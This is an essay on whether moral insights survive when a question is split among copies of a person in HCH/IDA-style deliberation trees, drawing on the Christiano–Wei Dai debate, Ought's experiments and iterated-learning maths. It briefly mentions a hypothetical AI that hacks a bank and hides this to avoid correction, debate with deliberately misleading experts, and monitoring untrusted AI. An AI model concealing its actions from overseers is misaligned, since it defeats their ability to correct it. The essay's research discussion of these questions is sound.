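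Cutting a question into small pieces seems more likely to prevent a moral insight than to stop one from being passed on. Once someone has had the insight, another copy can ask whether anyone has consulted the parent and whether the parent is still able to take part, and a node with no other information can combine the two replies.

The retained share would not show this kind of damage, because it is undefined when the writer has no insight to pass on. A tester would need to compare the tree's score with the score of a single copy that had thought about the whole case.

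### An impoverished overseer

Christiano knew about the translation problem before Wei Dai wrote his post, and he credited Wei Dai with the example. *Universality and security amplification* acknowledges that people have abilities nobody can break into pieces, but Christiano proposed to "go on breaking tasks down anyway" and accept the loss. As the pieces get smaller, the translation gets worse, until the system may know no French and can only recommend a dictionary. In effect, he would replace the original person with an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common queries.

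Christiano thought this might be acceptable if the impoverished overseer is still universal, meaning that enough copies of it could become arbitrarily capable. The copies would lack much of what the person knows, but they could learn it again from the outside world, including from human experts. An AI system could then store what it had learned in a form as rich as the original knowledge. Christiano did not claim to have proved that such an overseer would be universal.

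In the comments on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, he sketched how a tree might translate without any node reading a whole sentence. One node asks what a phrase could mean, others ask about its parts, and others check whether a proposed meaning fits similar sentences in a database. He had tried a game in which someone names a task that seems impossible to split and he suggests a way to split it. He found it very hard to get stuck.

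Wei Dai then gave Christiano an ambiguous sentence, which said that "some of the undisciplined children in his class" could never stay seated for long. Christiano's method easily found one reading, that some of the undisciplined children could not sit still. Wei Dai had also seen a second, that the undisciplined children in general tended not to sit still. Christiano wasn't sure the tree could find this one without searching a very large database or deliberately looking for nearby meanings. This is only one sentence, but it illustrates Wei Dai's worry quite well, because nothing obvious would prompt a system to look for another reading once it has found a sensible one.

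*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* also quotes a more encouraging example from Christiano. Two people argue about what an image shows, in front of a judge who can't see it. One says it is a cat because it has pointy ears, then supports the claim about the ears by describing the lines around them, and so on. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, and the judge looks at that pixel. After three rounds, Christiano believed the honest player could win quite easily. He took this as strong evidence that a tree could classify images by following the same steps in reverse.

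For the care home, half of this seems plausible. If one copy has read the whole case and claims that nobody asked the parent, another can check the claim by looking at one fact. To work in reverse, the copies in the tree would have to find that claim among all the others they could make, when none of them had seen the whole case. Moral disagreements also don't always come down to a single checkable fact like a pixel. Two copies may agree on every fact about the suitcase and the contract but still disagree about whether the family has wronged the parent.

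### Mistakes and bad intentions

Christiano also replied that Wei Dai had conflated two kinds of failure. In Wei Dai's example, a user asks an AI system to make some money, and the system hacks into a bank undetected, not knowing that the user would think this wrong. Christiano called this a lack of competence that would be easy to avoid. The system would be incorrigible only if it hid the hacking because it knew that the user would otherwise correct it. He hoped that cutting questions into small pieces would prevent incorrigible failures, even if it made ordinary mistakes more common.

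Christiano later set out the distinction in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*. If an assistant buys apples because it wrongly thinks someone wants them, he still calls it aligned, because it was trying to do what the person wanted. He says that an aligned system can make moral errors, and that fixing them is mostly a separate problem. Such a system would also try to find out more about what the person wants.

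This is a reasonable way to divide the work of building an assistant. If the assistant recommends the care home, the child can reply that nobody has spoken to the parent, and the assistant can change its advice. Christiano accepted that moral progress might be slower than other kinds because people could not automate it, and that dangerous misunderstandings might be more common. He was aiming for an AI system that could discuss those risks sensibly with people, and admit ignorance or hand a question to some other process.

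The reply is much weaker if the tree's answer is supposed to define the person's considered moral judgement. No user outside the definition can then point out what it omits, and an AI system that aimed at the tree's answer would have the same omission in its goal. Christiano made much the same distinction in the comments. He had earlier proposed to specify an AI system's goal indirectly, through what a person would conclude after long reflection. An omission by the tree would be part of the goal under that proposal, but it might be a correctable mistake in IDA, which uses the tree to train the system.

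Wei Dai also doubted that a system without human judgement would know when to admit ignorance. Christiano agreed that recognising one's own mistakes could be hard, but saw no reason to expect the system to be consistently overconfident. In the care-home case, the danger is that the copy combining the answers about the promise and the nursing has no sign that anything is missing, even if it is willing to admit ignorance.

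### Can the tree learn back what it lost?

Saunders pointed out that a low-bandwidth overseer has little to read and little time to think, but may have had any amount of preparation. AI safety researchers could write a manual in advance on how splitting requests can go wrong, and could test overseers with difficult queries. For moral questions, the manual might include the rule "Before you approve a decision about someone, find out whether anyone has asked them," which would solve the care-home case.

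Wei Dai objected that if overseers can't use their own tacit knowledge, they are "human transistors" who carry out an algorithm someone else has to write. Christiano answered that even people who see only small inputs can do far more than hand-written code, and that IDA might use an algorithm too slow to run directly. In ethics, the manual has the weakness McDowell saw in every moral code. For example, its rule about asking fails when the parent has advanced dementia.

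A tree could add to the manual as it learns. In an example from the same discussion, the overseer breaks a vase because no node knew that vases break. After a complaint, the system adds this fact to a database for nodes to look up next time. But it first has to work out which piece of its reasoning was at fault. Wei Dai observed that a programmer with faulty translation software can check whether each part's output makes sense as language. A node that sees only fragments can't do this. In a moral inquiry there may be no complaint, since the tree never finds out how the parent felt about the move.

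The remaining source is other people, but Wei Dai's main rejoinder was that learning from them brings back the same dilemma. Suppose the system wants to learn from someone who once moved her own mother into a home. If it gives her a long, detailed scenario, it may distort her views and then learn from the distorted views. If it asks only whether she consulted her mother, it learns little about why that mattered.

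The dilemma is less severe for things people wrote before any AI system spoke to them, such as letters and memoirs. The system's scenarios can't have distorted these, but some node still has to read long passages, so the reader is now at risk instead of the writer. An AI system could learn from the texts directly, without an overseer reading them. Wei Dai anticipated this and asked what the tree would then contribute. HCH has the added difficulty that such texts show what their writers thought about parents and promises, which may not be what this person would think on reflection.

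Christiano had already conceded that using outside knowledge means weighing its benefits against its risks. He claimed only that his plan might keep this problem separate from the problem of training the system. Wei Dai's reply doesn't refute that narrower claim, but it shows that outside knowledge is not a simple way to recover what was lost by splitting the question.

Neither Christiano nor Wei Dai regarded the matter as settled. Christiano called the post "a reasonable but not decisive objection" to his best guess about how amplification could work, and Wei Dai added a note that he had used the word "corrigibility" differently from Christiano. In November 2025, Wei Dai included corrigibility and IDA in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a list of difficulties he had tried to make clearer to others. In the comments, he wrote that Christiano had acknowledged some of his points about IDA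 and attempted solutions, "which I'm not convinced really work", but he gave no new argument.

During the original discussion, Wei Dai said he was uncertain enough about his conclusions to want experiments, and that he had sent the post to Andreas Stuhlmüller hoping Ought would run some. Christiano also wanted experiments that would show in detail how people break complex tasks into simpler ones. Such experiments could not use copies of one person, but they could show how much a group can understand when each member sees only a piece.

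## What did Ought's experiments find?

Between autumn 2018 and January 2020, Ought ran experiments in which people worked on problems while each seeing only a small part. It used people because it thought the AI systems of the time could not yet reason about open-ended questions. The participants solved mathematical puzzles in code, worked out what a critic thought of an album, and judged arguments about film reviews. None of these problems was moral, but the experiments were probably the closest anyone had come to running a deliberation tree with human workers.

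### Ten minutes each

In Relay, which Ben Goldhaber ran from September to November 2018, programmers worked on a problem one after another. Each had ten minutes with a shared notes document and a code editor, then left both to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. One of the simpler ones asks how many ways there are to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. A programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a typical problem, so ten minutes was rarely enough to understand a problem and make progress on it.

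The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. The low number solved may partly reflect how thinly they spread those hours. Slightly earlier, when 98 people had signed up, Ought counted 281 turns, or about seven per problem. Seven turns take 70 minutes, and one player working alone might have needed at least that long. Fifteen of the problems got fewer than five turns. The volunteers also had little chance to improve, because they averaged about three turns each and Ought found that people needed several to get a feel for the game. A good player makes a small contribution and leaves the work in better order for the next person, which most programmers don't do under time pressure.

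The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. They made substantial progress, but one line of their code handled the first digit of each number incorrectly, and the mistake was still there when the last player stopped. Correcting it would have taken seconds, but finding it required understanding both the problem and the code well enough to see that they did not match, which was hard to do in ten minutes. Other chains went better. Three players in a row solved a problem called Prize Strings by building on one another's work, and on another problem, 13 attempts brought the answer to within a hundred-millionth of the correct one.

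One participant later said that in some turns they could quickly understand the problem and follow the solution so far. In others they opened a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step, and a few times they spent the whole ten minutes reading it. They made the most progress when someone had left a well-defined task. For one problem about prime numbers, the task was to write a fast test of whether a number is prime, which they could do in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

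This advice is useful for programmers but less encouraging for anyone who hopes to pass on moral understanding, because the handover worked best when the next player did not need the understanding. In the care-home case, a node could leave an equally clear step, such as "find out whether anyone has asked the parent". But the node that writes this already has the insight, and a copy can carry out the step without sharing it. Completing the step may not help that copy much if someone then asks it about the live-in nurse.

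### Reading questions in 90-second pieces

Ought also had a program called Mosaic, which arranged work as a tree, much as HCH does, rather than passing it along a line as Relay did. In November and December 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour Mosaic sessions, each with 7 to 10 people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In six sessions, they answered reading questions from the SAT, a test for admission to American colleges. They usually had 90 seconds for each piece of work.

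A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so the group finished only a few. Ought suspected that the frantic pace made the task harder than necessary. It became more hopeful about limiting how much people could read and write, for instance to 400 characters, and giving them time to think. It was also confident that these participants could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and more time per question. Overall, Ought thought splitting up the work seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and it doubted that the sessions had reached the truly difficult part.

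### An honest expert and a malicious one

In March 2019, Ought began asking groups to choose between two answers instead of producing their own. Even moderately interesting tasks had needed enormous trees, and checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. The experiments' purpose had also become more specific. Ought's June 2019 talk, *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, is about how to make untrusted experts as helpful as experts who really want to help, even when nobody can tell directly whether their work is good.

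In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what the author of a review on the music site Pitchfork thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters, so never the whole review. Two experts had read it, and one gave an honest answer while the other gave a wrong answer that sounded plausible. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Both experts answered each question, and a different judge, under the same limits, had to decide which answer was honest, asking more questions if necessary. The process ended when judges chose without asking further questions. The experts could make misleading claims, but they could not lie about the review's exact wording or where in the text a quotation came from.

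Ought reported that it had not yet shown this to work reliably. In one tree, 22 people worked through 195 assignments and asked 42 sub-questions over more than two months without answering the main question, although a person could read the whole review in a few minutes. To keep trees from growing like this, Ought introduced a version in which the two experts agree on one path through the questions and concede the rest.

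Ought had also expected good strategies to emerge as more people tried to win. Some clever tactics did, but many depended on the rules of this game or on how music critics write. The more promising strategies included splitting each answer into claims and asking for evidence for each. Paul Christiano and William Saunders suggested that the judge ask the experts what procedure to use, and then follow it. In another strategy, the experts wrote a complete argument in advance so that others could check it piece by piece. None of these seemed sufficient on its own.

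This game is harder than HCH because the judge has to consider whether an expert is trying to fool them, while a copy that reads about the care home has no such worry about the writer. It is easier because the judge only has to pick one of two answers, and can do so without understanding why the critic liked the album. For example, if one expert keeps avoiding a question, that may be enough to show which answer is right.

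### One step of an argument per judge

The experiment that Ought published in January 2020 used complete written arguments. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, meaning that the expert was at least 90% sure. One claim was that the film took a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with several subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert chose quotations that counted against each step.

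Each judge saw only one step. Some saw the main claim and the subclaims, and said how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a single subclaim with the quotations for and against it. At least four people judged each step, and Ought combined their estimates by taking a percentile. For instance, the 25th percentile of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% is 17.5%. The group counted as accepting the claim only if the combined estimate for every step was above a set threshold.

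The analysis covered 2,722 judgements and 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. For comparison, some judges saw only the main claim, and others saw it with quotations but no subclaims. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the group accepted.

| What the judges worked from | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
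|---|---|---|---|
| The main claim alone | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| The main claim and quotations | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| A full tree, one step per judge | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

With full trees, the group accepted 11 claims, ten of them true, but rejected the other 14 true claims. The judges had not known the answers beforehand, since they were right on only 20 of 51 claims when they guessed from the claim alone. So the arguments did help, though rejecting every claim would have been 51% accurate.

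These figures are optimistic because Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each row after seeing the data. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, precision on the full trees drops to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59. The results also do not establish that full trees work better than quotations alone. Ought's employees wrote the claims knowing the experiment's purpose, and they had instructions to choose claims that suited trees of this size.

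Judges disagreed widely about the same step even when given the same evidence, though Ought had expected to combine several estimates to smooth out occasional mistakes. Judges also tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate for most steps was above 50%, even when the claim was false.

The last row of the table used the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%, so the group rejected a claim, roughly, if even one judge thought any of its steps less than 23% likely. Averaging the estimates would have let more false claims through. One person's doubt therefore counted for more than several people's confidence, and a tree would have to treat a felt tension the same way to preserve it. But this rule also rejected more than half of the true claims, and since Ought picked it afterwards, it might not do as well on new reviews.

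### What a quotation could not carry

To find out why the group went wrong, Ought examined nine false claims the group had accepted and 12 true ones it had rejected, using the 25th percentile and the 50% threshold. In several of these cases, the group seems to have failed to pass on tacit understanding.

One false claim said that a film was about a group of high-school activists. The quotations in its favour called the characters "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties, one of whom had graduated from college. Ought described the general pattern in terms of probabilities. Let S be the false claim, q the quotation and t the full text of the review. Then

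P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

The second expert could quote at most 200 characters to correct the first impression, and often no passage that short was enough. Sometimes 300 characters would have been enough, but in other cases the correction was spread across a review of perhaps 5,000 characters. Irony caused the same problem, because someone who sees only the ironic sentence is likely to take it literally.

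Two hundred characters would have been enough to convey the writer's tone. The second expert understood it and could have explained it in fewer than 100: "'Kids' is an insult here. They are adults, and one has graduated from college." The rules prohibited such explanations because experts can lie in their own words but not in a quotation. Ought proposed letting rebuttals include explanations. A node in HCH can already write anything, so this failure is weak evidence about whether copies could explain themselves.

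A second kind of failure is more worrying for HCH. In eight of the nine cases, judges failed to notice that an essential piece of evidence was missing. One claim said that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had reached the world although China had banned the film. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. Together these seem to establish the claim, but none of them shows that the politics were what the reviewer wanted people to see. The reviewer actually wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point out the gap, because missing evidence can't be quoted.

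A copy that combines separate answers about the promise and the nursing would be in much the same position as these judges. Wei Dai worried about people who see only fragments, but the judges saw all the subclaims and still missed a gap, perhaps because they were checking whether the subclaims were consistent with the claim rather than whether they established it.

In the example closest to what Polanyi had in mind, the group rejected a true claim. The reviewer liked a film about Ruth, a decent woman who silently puts up with other people's rudeness until she snaps. One paragraph describes an old racist at the nursing home where she works, a man revving his pickup truck in a traffic jam, and a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of the novel she is reading. Ought observed that no single sentence contains much about the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is favourable. A reader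 senses this from how closely and sympathetically the reviewer follows Ruth. An expert limited to short quotations can pass on what happened in the traffic jam or the bar, but not that impression.

Letting the expert explain would help less here than it did with the "brats". The expert could write that the reviewer is clearly on the film's side, but the judge would have to trust the expert. Ought expected larger trees to help. They would make room for more quotations, but if each judge still read only one or two sentences, no judge would read the whole paragraph. A larger message budget seems a more direct remedy, because the paragraph is only about 750 characters long, slightly more than the 2019 judges could read.

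In this case the understanding was tacit, but it came from something short that anyone could have copied out. The same may not be true of the node's unease about the care home. That unease might come from a single imagined scene that would fit into 750 characters, or it might have built up over several hours of thought that the node never wrote down.

### Did understanding transfer poorly?

Ought called its experiments exploratory and the results brittle, and said that the method could distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones. It did not conclude that understanding transferred poorly between the workers. The organisers of Relay concluded only that inexperienced players were probably less efficient than people working alone, and said "probably" because they had not compared the two rigorously.

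The experiments also did not measure understanding. In Relay, Ought recorded whether a chain found the right number, and in the later experiments it recorded which answer or claim the judges accepted. A Relay player may have understood the notes and still failed because they lacked the mathematical skill. Ought noted that some participants could not have solved these problems on their own, so it is hard to say how many failures the handovers caused.

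The film-review experiment comes nearest to supplying the numbers for a retained share. The experts' opinions served as the answer key, so they score 100% by definition. Judges who saw only the claim reached 55%, and the group that worked through the full trees reached 69%. That gives

(69 − 55) / (100 − 55) ≈ 31%

Two other settings that Ought reported for the full trees would give 9% or zero. But none of these figures is a real retained share. The judges never had to decide a new case, so a high score would have shown only that the right verdict reached them. Also, in half the trees, the expert who wrote the main argument was defending a false claim, so the reader's only help was the other expert's quotations.

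Ought's experiments show that when each worker has ten minutes or a few hundred characters, a group may need hours for something one person could finish in minutes, and may still get it wrong. Much of the time goes into reading what others have written. This is a good reason not to assume that a deliberation tree will work just because its members are competent. But the experiments did not test whether a thoughtful person could explain a moral insight to someone like themselves, so they are not evidence that this is impossible.

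### What would be different with copies?

Some of the difficulties arose because the workers were different people. Relay's players varied greatly in skill, and Ought found that players could not be sure that strangers earlier in the chain had avoided introducing errors. Copies of one person would have the same skill, know one another's habits, and be able to write shorter notes, such as "use the trick from my first chess program". The wide disagreement between judges would probably shrink but not disappear, since people do not always agree with themselves from one week to the next. Ought thought its instructions were partly to blame, and copies can misunderstand instructions too.

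Lack of practice need not be a problem in HCH. Someone could spend months learning to split questions and write good notes before being copied, and every copy would start with those skills. The participant who described Relay said it felt like working with themselves over time, as when they put a problem aside and later have to reconstruct what they were doing. Good notes saved them that effort. People can practise this alone, and it may prepare them better for HCH than working with strangers.

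A copy would still read no faster than the original person, so reading a ten-page document in a ten-minute turn would leave it no time to think. Shared memories do little to shorten the reading, because most of the document is about what the copies have done since they separated.

Mistakes might even last longer among copies, because they would all tend to trust the same line. When 41 different programmers look for a bug, one of them might have learned from experience to check that kind of line first.

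The 41 players also knew they had not finished, because Project Euler checks answers automatically. There is no such check for a moral question, so a tree that made the same kind of error about the parent would presumably give its answer and stop.

### Later tests

Most later work on splitting up tasks, including Ought's, used language models. Jeff Wu, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise novels. The model summarised short sections, then groups of those summaries, and kept going until it had one summary of the whole book. The people who trained it could judge each step without having read the book. For about 5% of books, the final summary was as good as one written by a person.

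The project showed that a tree of short texts can sometimes convey the plot of a novel, which was an advance on Ought's attempts with single-page reviews. But plot is the easiest part to convey, because each section contains events that a summary can list. If a chapter is quietly sympathetic to a character, as the film review was to Ruth, the first summary may omit that sympathy, and the model cannot recover it from summaries higher in the tree.

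In *Factor(T,U)*, Aaron Sandoval and Cody Rushing (2025) reported that factored cognition makes an untrusted AI system easier to monitor. This fits Christiano's hope that small pieces would make a system safer, but the result doesn't show how well one worker's understanding reaches another.

Two studies from 2026 tested question splitting with human raters. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-5-mini divide each question into subtasks, nearly nine on average. The model answered most of them itself, passed the roughly one fifth it was unsure about to people recruited online, and then combined all the results into a final answer. The researchers used this method only on 191 questions, chosen because the model had little confidence in its answers to them.

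Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, by 18 on very hard academic questions and by 10 on factual questions that people can look up. It fell by nearly 42 points on graduate-level science questions. The 191 questions were spread over eight datasets, so each of these figures is based on a couple of dozen questions at most. The gain on long texts is also weak evidence about human workers, because the model passed only 0.5% of the subtasks to people on those questions.

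On each of three datasets, the method brought no gain in judging whether an AI assistant was being deceptive. Xu and colleagues found that the model had divided up the topic of the conversation instead of the question of deception. If the conversation was about gardening, the subtasks covered the gardening advice, and none was to check whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Adding more workers would not have helped, because none of them would have been given that question. The same could happen in the care home case. A copy that splits the case into promises, fees and nursing would cover everything the family talked about but miss the wrong, which lies in how the family is going about the decision.

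Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried to correct this. Their model, Gemini, first stated the overall aim and then explained how each subtask served it. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, some with subtasks and some without, and took the most common answer among three raters. Accuracy was 62.5% without subtasks and 64.5% with them. The researchers did not establish that they assigned people to the conditions at random, so some of this small difference may come from differences between the people in each condition.

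Two of the tasks are closer to moral judgement than anything Ought tried. In one, people decided whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a plan. They judged detailed unsafe plans correctly 89.7% of the time without subtasks and 84.9% with them. In the other, they read two replies from an AI assistant and said which one the user had preferred. Accuracy was 46.1% without subtasks and 44.7% with them, a difference of about six questions out of 412.

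Subtasks improved accuracy slightly overall, but their effect depended on whether the model's own answer was right. When it was right, people with subtasks did 11.5 points better. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The model had usually filled in answers to the subtasks, including 96% of those on a dataset about cultural knowledge. The study therefore tests how people use ready-made answers as much as it tests splitting questions. A node near the top of a tree also works from ready-made answers, but they come from copies of itself, which it may be even less inclined to doubt.

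In one example, a user asked whether there were studies of harmful effects of music on hormones, and the assistant's two replies made the same four points. The first reply ended by asking whether these points resembled what the user had seen in a movie, and the second ended with a generic paragraph. The user preferred the first, as did all three people who read only the replies. In the version with subtasks, the model had written that the user's message did not mention a movie and that the first reply therefore ended with something irrelevant. All three people who saw this version chose the second reply.

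Shi and colleagues picked this case because the two groups disagreed so completely, so we can't use it to estimate how often such cases occur. The raters also did not see the earlier conversation, in which the user may well have mentioned a movie. The message they saw did not mention one, and once the model had made checking for this a subtask with a correct answer, a reader had little reason to wonder why the assistant would ask about a movie.

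## What happens to an insight over many hand-offs?

The copy that sees what is wrong with the care-home plan reports to the copy above it. In a deep tree, the insight passes through several copies, each of which writes a new message for the next, and it lasts only if each one forms it again from the message it reads. In Ought's Relay experiment, a faulty line of code reached the last of 41 players intact, but the players didn't have to understand the line to pass it on.

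### Stories that become ordinary

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied chains of hand-offs by adapting a parlour game called Russian Scandal. One person reads a text, puts it away and writes down what they remember. The next person reads that version and does the same. Bartlett called this serial reproduction and reported the results in his book *Remembering* (1932). In *Experiments on Remembering* (1995), a chapter of the book's modern edition, he explains that stories, designs and even modes of conduct reach a "thoroughly conventionalised form" as they pass through a group.

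Bartlett's best-known text was a Native American folk tale, *The War of the Ghosts*. Some warriors in a canoe invite two young men to join a raid. One declines because he might be killed and his relatives don't know where he has gone. The other goes along, comes to think the warriors are ghosts, and dies the next morning. By the tenth retelling in one of Bartlett's chains, the story had lost its supernatural elements, and the first man stayed behind because he had an old mother at home who depended on him.

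His reason changed from what his relatives knew to what his mother needed. Both concern family, but Bartlett's readers would have expected the second. A chain of copies could easily change the care-home case in the same way, turning "nobody has told the parent" into "the parent needs looking after", which is almost an argument for the move. Bartlett also passed arguments along his chains and found that they tended to shrink to "a bald expression of conventional opinion".

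In *Misremembering Bartlett*, Ost and Costall warn against concluding from this that memory always distorts. Bartlett chose the folk tale because it came from an unfamiliar culture and was likely to change. He also thought the experiment itself encouraged people to shorten what they had read. According to his theory, people fit new material into patterns they already have, which he called schemas, so material that fits should survive fairly well. In 1923 he wrote that stories are often remarkably persistent within one group.

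Copies of one person share so much that they should have no trouble passing on what they all half know already. What one copy has newly learned is harder to pass on, because a fresh copy doesn't already have it.

*The serial reproduction of an urban myth* compared the folk tale with a story about a vanishing hitchhiker that people had already been retelling for a century. Sixteen chains of five students passed on both stories. On average, their versions kept 24% of the details of the hitchhiker story and 21% of those of the folk tale. Half the chains wrote as if for a police officer and half as if for a friend. Writing for the officer raised the share of details kept from 20% to 25%, but this advantage applied only to the hitchhiker story and had disappeared by the fourth reader. If the same holds for moral messages, telling copies to report carefully will help least with unfamiliar points,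 even though those need the most care.

These students wrote from memory, whereas a node can reread the message as it writes. It need not forget anything, but it still has to decide what matters enough to include in its report. Bartlett's readers also wrote alone, and he acknowledged that telling a story to listeners is very different.

### The feeling may outlast the reason

Bartlett thought that people first form an "attitude" to what they read. Wagoner (2015), in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, describes this as a general impression or summary feeling, such as surprise, suspicion or doubt. When people later try to remember what they read, they often construct something that justifies the impression. A felt tension about the care home is such an attitude, so successive copies might pass on the unease and keep inventing new reasons for it.

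*Emotional Valence of Narratives Is Preserved Across Multiple Retellings*, by Breithaupt, Li and Kruschke, reports what was then the largest retelling experiment, with 19,086 retellings from 12,840 people. Stories stayed about as positive or negative as they began, even after repeated retelling. This gives some hope that the messages reaching a node near the top of a tree of hand-offs would at least still convey that something was wrong. But the study is about stories rather than moral judgements, and a sad story can stay equally sad while its readers change their minds about who is to blame.

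It might then look in the wrong place. In one of Bartlett's early experiments, which Wagoner describes, people saw a design for a fraction of a second and then drew it. Someone who called it a pick-axe drew pointed prongs, and someone who called it a turf-cutter drew a rounded blade. Similarly, if the first reader calls the unease "guilt about the promise", the next may fill in details about promises, and later readers won't learn that the parent was left out.

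### Why a chain drifts back to where it began

*How memory biases affect information transmission* analyses serial reproduction mathematically, starting from Bartlett's suggestion that chains come to reflect the biases of people's memories. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) gives a more general result. It studies how languages change when each person learns from someone who learned in the same way, which is called iterated learning, but its mathematics applies equally well to moral views.

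Suppose a reader is deciding which view h the writer holds. The reader's prior, P(h), is the probability they give to that view before reading the message d. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, which is the probability after reading it:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)

Here P(d | h) is the chance that someone with view h would write message d, and P(d) is the message's average probability over all views. Griffiths and Kalish first consider readers who sample a view from the posterior. A reader who finds a view 69% likely adopts it 69% of the time, then writes a message based on whichever view they adopted.

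With readers like this, the chance that someone holds a view gets closer and closer to the prior as the chain gets longer, whatever the first writer thought. To see why, suppose the views in the chain already follow the prior. The next reader then holds view h with probability

Σ P(h | d) P(d) = Σ P(d | h) P(h) = P(h)

where the sums run over all possible messages. The prior therefore reproduces itself. As long as no view is impossible to leave and readers don't simply alternate between views, the chain settles there from any starting point. Griffiths and Kalish explain that the first reader's evidence enters the chain only once, whereas the prior affects every step. Longer or clearer messages slow the drift but don't change where it ends. When people in a later experiment learned a relation between two quantities from one another's answers, their chains did converge on what learners were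 inclined to expect.

The proof assumes that all readers have the same prior and know how writers produce their messages. This is a simplification for people learning a language, but it is close to true for copies of one person, whose shared prior is the view that person began with. In a long enough chain, the copies could therefore do a great deal of thinking and still end up with the person's original opinion.

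Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of the prior as the amount of evidence someone would need before adopting a view, which also depends on things like the limits of their memory. The prior need not be a belief the person would state. Someone can sincerely think they have an open mind about care homes and still take a lot of persuading.

### A worked chain

Suppose there are only two views of the care-home plan. The old view is that the plan is fine as long as the parent gets good nursing, and the new view is that it is wrong because the family is deciding without the parent. The first sender holds the new view. For illustration, suppose also that a fresh copy gives the new view a probability of 0.2, and that a message matches its sender's view 90% of the time.

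If the message supports the new view, the reader's posterior for that view is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.692

If the message comes out wrong and supports the old view, the posterior for the new view is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 0.027

The first happens 90% of the time and the second 10%, so the chance that a sampling reader holds the new view after one hand-off is

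0.9 × 0.692 + 0.1 × 0.027 ≈ 0.626

About three-quarters of the losses come from readers who received the right message and went back to the old view anyway.

A sender with the old view still produces a reader with the new one about 9.4% of the time, so the chance that the reader has the new view after two hand-offs is 0.626 × 0.626 + 0.374 × 0.094, or about 0.43.

Readers who always adopt the likelier view, by contrast, accept the new view whenever the message supports it, because its probability is then 0.692, which is more than a half. The chance that a reader holds the new view is therefore 0.9 after one hand-off and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 after two.

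| Hand-offs | Chance of the new view if readers sample | Chance if readers adopt the likelier view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.756 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

A copy that has read nothing would hold the new view with probability 0.2. If the score is the probability of holding the view, the retained share for sampling readers is (0.626 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or about 53%, after one hand-off, 28% after two, and 4% after five.

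The right-hand column approaches 0.5. Errors in the messages gradually erase the first sender's view, even though these readers don't drift back to the prior. A chain that started with the old view would also end at 0.5, so the last copy would be equally likely to hold either view, regardless of which one the first sender held.

Readers who adopt the likelier view can also do much worse than readers who sample. Griffiths and Kalish's analysis implies that, in this setting, they accept an unlikely view only if its prior is higher than the messages' error rate. Suppose a fresh copy gave the new view a probability of 0.05. A message in its favour would raise this only to 0.32, so every such reader would reject it and the insight would disappear at the first hand-off. A sampling reader would keep it 29% of the time. More surprising insights are more likely to be lost this way.

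Real people are probably somewhere between the two. Griffiths and Kalish cite evidence that people often choose options in proportion to how probable they think each one is, and people's answers to the same moral dilemma vary from week to week. A node could follow an instruction to adopt the better-supported view, but only if it could tell which view that was.

The prior of 0.2 may also be too low. The reader knows that the writer spent hours on the case, and might reasonably think the writer is as likely as not to have reached the new view. If every reader started from 0.5, the new view would survive one hand-off with probability 0.82 and five with probability 0.55, even if they sampled. But this trust would help a mistaken insight just as much.

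### Why a tree need not behave like a chain

A tree can include many copies without having many levels. If each copy asks ten questions, three levels contain 111 copies, and a report from the bottom reaches the top in two hand-offs. For sampling readers, the chance of the new view after two hand-offs is 0.43. In a tree with ten levels, a report needs nine hand-offs, and the chance is barely above 0.2. On these numbers, asking more questions at each level is better than adding levels, although the copy at the top then has more to read.

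A parent node also reads several answers at once. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, and Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009), in *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, examined iterated learning in social arrangements other than a single line. In the care-home example, the reader's odds on the new view are multiplied by nine for each message in favor and divided by nine for each message against. If three nodes have reached the new view separately and their messages go wrong independently, a sampling reader who combines the three messages adopts the new view with probability 0.89, up from 0.63 with one message.

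But an insight often occurs to only one node. If the other two hold the old view and the parent node gives all three messages equal weight, the chance falls to 0.14, which is lower than the 0.2 for a copy that has read nothing. The parent node could avoid this by treating one report of unease as a reason to investigate rather than as one vote out of three.

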